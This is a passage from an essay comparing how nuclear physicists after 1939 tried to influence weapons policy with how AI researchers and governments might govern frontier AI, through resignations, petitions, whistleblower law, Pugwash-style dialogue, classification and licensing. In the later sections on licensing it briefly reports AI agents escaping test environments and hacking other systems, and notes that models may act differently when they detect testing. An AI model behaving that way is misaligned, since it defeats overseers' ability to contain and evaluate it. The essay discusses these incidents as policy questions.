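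The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, also questions the story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved thought they couldn't stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. To the extent that states settled the line between peaceful and military use, they did so by negotiation, and Röhrlich denies that physics drew it for them. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been arguments about where that line lies.

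This answers Klyman and Piliero only in part. Negotiators could at least argue about how far a country might enrich its uranium, which inspectors can measure. Developers are trying to draw similar lines inside a single model. For example, Anthropic's classifiers send requests about hacking to a weaker model. These lines are harder to defend, because an honest request and a malicious one may use the same words.

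Patel's own example of industrialisation also counts against him a little. It eventually produced nuclear weapons, and governments took ownership of the nuclear material as well as banning harmful uses. The journalist Derek Thompson, in an interview about Anthropic, suggested that the nuclear analogy holds only for the parts of the technology that are like nuclear weapons. That seems right, and it suits Patel's proposal to regulate specific dangers. But researchers often can't tell which part they are working on. An improvement in training may help a model as much with finding security flaws as with writing spreadsheets.

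Withholding research therefore sacrifices more benefits when the research has many uses. The world lost very little when Turner's plutonium paper stayed out of print in 1940, but withholding a better training method could delay medical research as well as attacks. This is the strongest part of the objection to Szilard's example. A researcher can justify withholding a specific, dangerous technique much more easily than a general advance.

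Hatz also defends the comparison by pointing out that much of the work she reviewed doesn't need the two technologies to be alike. Some writers take concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, and use them to describe how AI rivalry differs. Others look for warnings, and finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful to them. A third group uses the ambitious proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people once discussed giving a dangerous technology to an international body.

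These benefits are real, but if the defence counts both a match and a mismatch as lessons, no difference between the fields could count against making the comparison. Hatz also selected studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her review can show what such writers gain from that history, but not whether they would have learned more from aviation or genetics. The comparison is most useful when it leads to a claim that could turn out to be wrong, such as that a small group of laboratories can keep a secret only if each believes the others are keeping it.

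### Do AI researchers agree about the danger?

The most detailed recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if organisations took no further precautions and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones. These are the averages for four of the highest-rated risks.

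| Risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimated chance of catastrophe without further precautions was at least 10 per cent, but the definition of catastrophe was broad. It included more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or damage to society on a similar scale. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

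The panel agreed much less about what to worry about most, and had no single shared fear like that of Szilard's circle. When each expert chose three main concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. Random choice would have put each risk on 12.5 per cent.

For estimates of extinction risk, researchers still rely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of those surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome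 that bad.

The answer depends heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees' median estimate was about 50 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models. The models' answers varied much less than the human experts', but their figures probably came from published polls.

In early 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, twice the median in the 2023 survey. Fermi called that remote, but Rabi disagreed. Much of the disagreement in AI is of the same kind, and more data on probabilities won't resolve it, because people can accept the same figure and still disagree about what it obliges them to do. Ord noticed this at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI developers and safety researchers both claimed to be making conservative assumptions. The developers meant that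 they would not assume surprisingly fast progress, while the safety researchers meant that they would.

Saeri and colleagues' panel came closer to agreement on who should act. For nearly all the risks, it gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. By contrast, most of the physicists who pushed hardest for secrecy were refugees from Hitler's Europe, and they were trying to prevent something they expected to happen to themselves.

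AI researchers have a form of agreement across rival countries that the physicists lacked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out shared priorities for safety research, and its steering committee included Andrew Yao and Lan Xue from China alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Szilard's list never included a German colleague. But researchers give up very little by agreeing on what to study, whereas Szilard was asking people not to publish their best results.

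## Which of the physicists' own forms of protest and advice could researchers use?

Once the Army took over fission research, physicists could no longer decide among themselves what to publish. They could still resign or advise their superiors, and after the war they could campaign in public and meet colleagues from the other side. They tried all of these, with very uneven results, and AI researchers have since tried a version of each.

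### Leaving

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. In March he heard General Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. *Rotblat Account* calls this "a disagreeable shock", but Rotblat stayed another nine months. He told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who described their exchange in The New York Review of Books, that news from Europe finally persuaded him to go. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

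In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. His departure had no visible effect on the project. Security officers had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. He could disprove most of it, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The officers threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so he couldn't make the moral argument to anyone who might have followed him. He agreed to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

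Rotblat later worked out why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory was right, and these scientists meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers, and the majority, he believed, were content to let other people decide. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports Richard Feynman saying that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

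Waiting for the first atomic bomb test was a mistake for any physicist who wanted a say in how the bomb was used. The test took place on 16 July 1945, but the committee advising President Truman had already recommended on 1 June that he use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. An AI researcher who plans to speak up only once a system is plainly dangerous also risks being too late to influence how it is used.

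Refusal carries more weight when a group announces it before the work begins. In 1957, when West Germany was debating nuclear weapons for its army, a group of leading German scientists declared in the Göttingen Manifesto that none of them would help make, test or deploy any. Mian, a physicist at Princeton, treats the manifesto as a continuation of Szilard's idea that scientists should answer for their work. West Germany never built a bomb, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not, so the scientists were refusing work their government had no firm plan to ask of them.

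Similarly, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the pledge.

People who leave AI labs can usually say why, which Rotblat could not. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. That week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI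 within a week. These were hardly a joint protest, since Sharma intended to study poetry and Hitzig was worried about what advertisers might do with what users confided to ChatGPT.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was closer to Rotblat's. Coxon had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. According to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, Anthropic's head of alignment echoed his concerns and admitted that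 the company had no clear way to align powerful AI systems.

Four days later Dario Amodei published his essay urging the industry to slow down together. Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure, but there is no evidence that it prompted the essay. The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's August pause had already drawn wide attention to the subject.

What researchers do after resigning also matters. Rotblat gave up weapons work and spent the rest of his career on medical physics. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Within weeks he was working for Anthropic. Moves like this may strengthen the more careful lab, but they also strengthen a competitor in the race the researcher objected to, and they leave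 the old employer with fewer people likely to object.

### Warning from inside

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had solved its main problems, and its scientists had time to think about what would follow. A committee of seven, led by the German-born Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a secret report for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, whether by secrecy or by buying up uranium, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapon. It proposed showing the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

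They also argued to readers who thought such an agreement was hopeless that, without one, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb. The country should therefore delay revealing it while building up its stock.

The Franck Report forecast the arms race far better than Groves did. It said other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Its forecast of the bomb's power was much worse. It predicted that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT would be possible in ten years, but the Nagasaki bomb exceeded that within two months. The Chicago scientists' doubt that the first bombs could make Japan surrender rested partly on this error, which they presumably made because they knew little of what Los Alamos had achieved. An employee who sees only one team's work at an AI lab could make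 the same kind of mistake, and a manager could use it to dismiss the rest of the warning.

Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, sent the report on with a covering memo, which Byers reads as an attempt to blunt the report's effect. He assured Stimson that a panel of scientists would consider the matter and reply within days. The panel, made up of Compton himself, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, answered four days later that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

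Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman. He no longer expected to prevent the bombing, but he wanted scientists to be on record against it on moral grounds. He toned down the wording after colleagues objected to it. The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it.

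Wigner took a copy of Szilard's petition to Oak Ridge, where at least 67 people signed a separate text that asked for a demonstration. Gest, who was one of them, decades later counted about 150 signatures on the versions in the National Archives (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). The Army stopped the petition at Oak Ridge on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it. Secrecy also limited the number of possible signers, since most people on the project didn't know they were building a bomb.

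Truman never saw the petition. Documents Gest found show that Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, so he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and an assistant put it in a secret file. The War Department later explained in a memo that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel. Ord attributes Truman's not seeing the petition to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, but Byrnes's part came earlier, in May, when Szilard visited him and made a poor impression.

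Nichols also reinterpreted the scientists' opinions. A poll in Chicago found that 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, while 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. In his letter to Groves, Nichols cited both figures as support for the existing plans. In a 1987 book he added them together and concluded that 61 per cent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. He could equally have added the 46 per cent to those who preferred a demonstration in the United States and concluded that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration first.

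Some signers of Szilard's petition may have lost their jobs for signing it. Ord writes that Groves fired many of them. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found lists in the same file that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. He concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. But the whole project was shrinking after the war, so the dates alone don't show why people left. The government kept the petition secret until 1958.

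AI employees have written letters too. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism and to let staff raise risks with boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI had just dropped exit terms under which people could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise silence. In July 2026 senior staff of several labs went further and asked the government, in a signed statement, to help with a global effort to slow down.

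Szilard had no lawful way to bypass Groves, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some researchers a lawful way to bypass their managers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly.

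These rules address several of the problems of July 1945, above all that an intermediary could withhold a report. They would have done less for the Franck committee, whose members were predicting that a lawful decision would start an arms race, not accusing the Army of an unsafe procedure. A researcher who thinks her company is speeding up a dangerous race with China has much the same complaint. SB 53 probably doesn't cover it, particularly if she works on training models instead of on safety. The law also doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper.

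### Going to the public

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the secret that had kept the scientists quiet. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. The bill would have created an atomic energy commission that military officers could run in some circumstances, and imposed heavy penalties for disclosing information. The House committee held one day of hearings, at which Groves, Bush and others close to the War Department spoke in favour of the bill.

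Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had formed local associations by then, and some of them went to Washington. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that they "talked and acted as if they were the world's guilty men", and that a few spoke of breaking security rules to force a showdown. They founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. Civic groups joined them, including the League of Women Voters, a trade union federation and the Farm Bureau. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the committee gave the scientists another day of hearings on 18 October, where Szilard and Herbert Anderson testified.

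Truman then withdrew his support. A Senate committee, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a new bill that put five civilians in charge. Groves opposed it, but the Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July.

The scientists were divided throughout. According to the Atomic Archive, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the May–Johnson bill acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings. Few of the project's most famous scientists besides Szilard joined the campaign against the bill. The campaign succeeded largely because younger scientists were organised and willing to explain the subject to anyone in Congress who would listen. The Federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*.

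Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, also helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine meant to inform the public about the bomb. In January 1946 he asked the Army to declassify the report for the campaign, and the *Bulletin* printed it in May. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the versions and finds that the censors removed political passages with no technical content. They inked over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in an original copy. It appears to express the fear that an unannounced attack would make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany". The report's advice had failed in secret in June 1945, but a year later it was useful as evidence that the scientists had thought seriously about politics before the bomb fell.

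The scientists obtained civilian control, although the armed forces kept a formal liaison committee. They did not get the openness they had asked for. Esposito (2008), in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the Early Britain's Way to Nuclear Energy*, shows that Congress turned a bill for spreading basic information into one for controlling it. The final Act even barred Americans from passing the secrets to Britain, whose scientists had helped to discover them. The museum concludes that the Act relaxed the restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge, but Esposito is right about its main effect.

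Machine learning's best-known public appeals have been open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed, but no lab announced a pause. In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human ability until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did politicians from the left and right. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

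That is many times the membership of the Federation, but signing takes little effort, and the statement wasn't about a specific bill. The physicists of 1945 had a bill to defeat, a sympathetic senator with an alternative, and members of Congress who knew that they did not understand the subject. Campaigns over state laws are a closer match. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, which also contains the whistleblower rules. The employees were only one of many groups involved, but losing a fight and then getting a weaker law resembles what happened in 1946 more than any open letter does.

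Researchers who push for AI regulation would also face better-funded opposition than the physicists did. Groves had prestige but no campaign money. In August 2025 a group including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

### Talking across borders

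Bohr tried to prevent the arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 he proposed that the Allies tell the Soviet Union about the project, so that they could bring the country into a system of international control instead of surprising it. Roosevelt listened sympathetically and sent him to London. Churchill rejected the idea angrily, and in September he and Roosevelt signed a note that turned it down and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. Einstein suggested to Bohr that the two of them write directly to leading scientists they knew in the important countries. Bohr declined because he thought they should respect wartime security.

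Ord argues that, in hindsight, the plan had little downside because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. He also doubts that anyone can say it would have prevented the Cold War. Stalin had his own reasons for wanting a bomb, and learning of the project officially would not have removed them.

Scientists built a lasting channel between the United States and the Soviet Union only after both countries had hydrogen bombs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Einstein and others, that called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. ISYP's *What is Pugwash?* says that Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born businessman, offered to host the meeting in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957, including Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist, and Rotblat did much of the organising. Participants speak for themselves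 and mostly off the record, according to Rethinking Security (2025), so a physicist can try out an idea that his government has not approved and report the reaction at home.

Supporters credit these Pugwash Conferences with a long list of treaties. British Pugwash (2025) gives the example of a 1962 meeting at which American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of sealed "black boxes" that would record earthquakes and underground explosions without on-site inspectors. It says this idea influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But that treaty banned tests only in the air, in space and under water. The two governments had failed to agree on how to check underground tests, where the boxes would have been needed, so the connection is looser than British Pugwash suggests. The conferences may still have helped by showing each side that the other's experts were serious. Seismic stations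 now monitor for underground tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has yet to enter into force.

A 1972 memorandum by Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, is more persuasive in one respect, because he wrote it for the Soviet Academy of Sciences rather than for the Western public. In the memorandum, which is among his papers and is reproduced in slides from ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, he credits Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the treaty that limited missile defences. But he also had a reason to tell his superiors that the meetings were worthwhile.

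The physicist von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. His first example was the partial test ban treaty. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini spread fallout over a wide area, and public alarm grew for years before the treaty. On this account, the expert contacts mattered because the public was demanding a result.

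The closest counterpart in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University took part, and all three later served on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Such contact is easier than it was for Bohr, because most AI research isn't secret and nobody needs a government's permission to discuss it.

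However, Pugwash discussed weapons that belonged to governments, and several participants advised those governments. AI models belong mostly to companies, and the scientists at the dialogues are mainly professors, who can neither speak for a company nor see what it is training. Company heads can speak for their companies, but all four who endorsed a joint slowdown in September 2026 run Western firms, so the plan has no Chinese party. It might be useful to send people from the labs' safety teams to these dialogues, as individuals and off the record. They would have to be careful about trade secrets and competition law, but the Cold War physicists were able to discuss bombs without revealing designs.

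### Did they fail because they were not in charge?

Drawing on the years before Hiroshima, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that anyone who wants to affect a decision reliably has to be the person who makes it, and that fame, expertise, access and good arguments are not enough. Bohr had all four and still came under suspicion. In Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Lerangis develops the case by contrasting Szilard with Vannevar Bush. Bush spent the late 1930s learning how Washington worked, won support from the Army, Congress and Roosevelt's closest aide, and got approval for his research committee in a meeting of less than ten minutes. Szilard could collect signatures, but he had no organisation behind him and nothing to bargain with.

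Bush later ignored almost anything that did not come through official channels. When Lawrence pressed him about fission in 1941, Bush told him flatly that Bush was in charge. Yet he admitted in his memoirs that his own committee had been set up by going around the established channels.

The argument explains the summer of 1945 well, but it explains the following year less well. In the autumn of 1945 the scientists still held no office, yet they helped defeat a bill that the President, the War Department and Bush himself supported. Lerangis concedes that this worked "to an extent", but points out that control went to civilians, not scientists. Most of the campaigners had asked for civilian control, though, so it is strange to judge them by Szilard's private wish for a ruling class of scientists.

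A better explanation of the difference is that the decision of 1945 was secret and nearly final, while the law of 1946 was debated in public and could still be changed. Truman had received advice to use the bomb ten days before Franck's committee finished its report. The few officials involved, most of whom assumed the bomb would be used, could ignore the scientists without consequences. Members of Congress answered to voters, and some wanted the scientists' help.

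Putting scientists in charge would not have been enough either. Four scientists sat on the panel that advised Stimson, which brought them closer to the decision than Franck or Szilard, and they recommended military use. They may have been right, given the deaths they expected in an invasion of Japan, but their access did not give the views of the scientists in Chicago any more influence.

AI is a fairer test of the Burja and Lerangis view, because some researchers now make the decisions themselves. Lerangis wonders what would have happened if Szilard had built the bomb in his own organisation. Amodei and his colleagues came close to this when they left OpenAI and started Anthropic. As owners, they could withhold Mythos Preview and refuse two of the Pentagon's demands, which no employee could have done. But they had no control over rival companies, and Amodei still wanted the government's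 permission for a joint slowdown.

### What researchers have to bargain with

A protest from someone an employer can't replace is harder to ignore. The best physicists on the Manhattan Project had this leverage, since money could not produce more of them in time, but they never used it together. Army rules at Chicago allowed scientists to discuss such matters only in twos and threes, and those at Los Alamos were working as fast as they could. The Chicago scientists began to protest when their part of the work was mostly complete, so they had little left to withhold. A walkout at Los Alamos would have disrupted the project, but hardly anyone there had considered one.

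AI researchers are scarce too, and unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, they can move to a competitor within weeks. In 2025 companies reportedly offered a few of them more than $100 million to switch. Being able to leave gives researchers bargaining power, as OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

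The researchers used this power to reverse a decision by a board whose duty was to the company's charitable mission, which is some evidence about their motives. Many of them also held shares whose value would have collapsed if the company had fallen apart. Staff who own part of a lab lose money when they stop its work, so a strike over safety is harder to organise than a strike to save the firm. Moving to a rival also harms the first employer more than it slows the field.

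Meanwhile AI is taking over some of the work that makes researchers valuable. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. Suppose that a share $s$ of a lab's researchers stop work, and that AI can do a share $a$ of what they did. If the AI simply fills in for them, the lab's output falls to

$$1 - s(1 - a)$$

of its normal level. When half the researchers walk out and AI can do 80 per cent of their work, the lab keeps 90 per cent of its output. But if every project also needs the other 20 per cent, and only people can do it, a walkout by half of them could halve the number of projects. (A lab would move its remaining people to the tasks that only they can do, so the real loss would probably lie somewhere in between.)

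The share $a$ probably differs from person to person. A lab can give much of its coding to AI because engineers can test whether the programs work. Inventing a new training method is probably harder to hand over, because somebody has to judge which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and whether the results mean what they seem to. A lab that relied on AI during a walkout would still need people to make those judgments.

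A lab could probably use AI models to replace people who mainly write code long before it could replace the researchers who come up with new methods, and those researchers are few enough to meet in one room. If they want to set conditions for their work, as the Göttingen scientists did, they are likely to have more bargaining power now than in a few years, because the models are improving quickly.

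## Which state controls from the nuclear era could carry over?

A government can bind every company in its jurisdiction, while conditions that researchers win from one employer do not bind its rivals. Several governments together could bind nearly everyone with enough chips to train a frontier model. After 1945 governments tried to control nuclear technology by classifying research, licensing reactors, and requiring reactor owners to insure against accidents. They also discussed handing the dangerous parts of the industry to an international owner, but never agreed to do so. People have since proposed AI versions of all these controls.

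### Secrecy by law

Restricted Data, a category Congress created in 1946, covers information about designing, making and using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate energy. Most official secrets become secret when somebody decides to classify a document, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a professor working without government money, and stays secret until officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1940 Turner could choose whether to publish his plutonium paper, a choice that an American physicist with the same idea in 1947 would not have had.

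Only one court has directly considered whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how the United States could restrict AI research without losing in court. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal judge to block it, and he did, reasoning that free speech could not extend to information that might end everyone's freedom to speak. A newspaper then printed a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court has ruled on the rule. This was the only time the government used the rule to stop a publisher, and the information still became public.

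Prosecutors rarely use the rule either, partly because a public trial can confirm a secret or reveal more of it.

Mark and Scher examine a similar scheme for AI, in which agencies could classify dangerous methods no matter who discovered them. The main difficulty is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Under the standard that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated that kind of destruction by AI.

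The evidence of danger has grown since then, because AI models have broken into a real company's systems. But the court would ask about the damage from the publication itself. A paper on cheaper training might make many later models slightly more capable, in ways its author can't predict, and a government lawyer would struggle to name the damage it would directly cause. The lawyer would have a much easier case against instructions for making a particular pathogen. The law therefore suits a secret like Turner's better than it suits most machine learning research.

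Courts may also treat a model's weights differently from the algorithm used to train it. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export his encryption program. Judges were more willing to protect the version of a program that people read than the version that only a computer uses. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not weights. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing an open-weight model than a professor from describing how to train one.

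Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could classify privately produced AI research. No agency has that power now, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to point to clear authority from Congress before they regulate matters of great economic importance.

Even a valid classification law for AI would be hard to enforce, because anyone can post a file online. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, shared top-secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in an online chat group, even though he had passed a security check. An AI law would apply to many people who had never been checked. Chinese companies could also go on publishing whatever Americans had to keep secret. A narrower scheme, limited to people who accept secrecy in return for government money or data, would avoid most of the constitutional problems, but it would miss the frontier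 labs unless they chose to join.

### Permission before the machine runs

An American company that wants a nuclear power station needs permission to build it and permission to run it, and has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant is safe. Under safety goals that the commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death. As a working guide, the commission uses a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of damage to the core. With 94 reactors running, a fleet exactly at that limit would damage a core about once a century. (The goals are guidance, and applicants mostly have to satisfy detailed technical rules.)

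Engineers estimate such small chances by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years, and its backup generators all fail once in 1,000 attempts to start them. The yearly chance of both is

$$\frac{1}{30} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{30{,}000},$$

which is within the limit even if core damage always follows. The calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators.

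Some researchers want AI developers to carry the same burden of proof. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Engineers estimate a reactor's risk by multiplying failure rates, but no such rates exist yet for frontier models. Engineers can measure how often a generator fails by starting it 1,000 times under much the same conditions, but a model may behave differently when it is given a new task or detects that it is being tested.

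Labs have begun to write safety cases instead, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's case for the model that got online in September 2026 rested on a false assumption, and reactor engineers made the same kind of mistake about Fukushima's generators. But a reactor owner has to persuade a regulator, whereas OpenAI itself decided whether to accept the safety case it had written.

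The European Union comes closest to having such a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train normally have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. They do not need a licence to put a model on the market, however, so the Commission has to find any fault.

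The Commission may soon test how far these powers go. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the European rules apply too late, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did their damage during testing. A reactor owner, by contrast, needs permission before construction starts.

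An American licensing agency would face two further problems, speed and free speech. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting drafting. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, agents would handle tasks four times as long by the end of an eight-month process. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. That would help, but public comments also let outsiders point out a rule's mistakes, and a new agency regulating a technology few people understand will make some.

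Licensing is more likely than classification to survive a First Amendment challenge, provided the agency has clear standards, decides promptly and lets applicants appeal to a court. But when a licence restricts speech, the government must also justify each refusal. That conflicts with affirmative safety, under which the developer has to prove that its model is safe and uncertainty counts against it. If courts treated a model as protected speech, uncertainty would count against the regulator instead, and AI regulation would lose the most useful part of the nuclear system. A licence for large training runs might avoid this, because operating a data centre looks much less like speech than releasing a model does.

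### Who pays for an accident?

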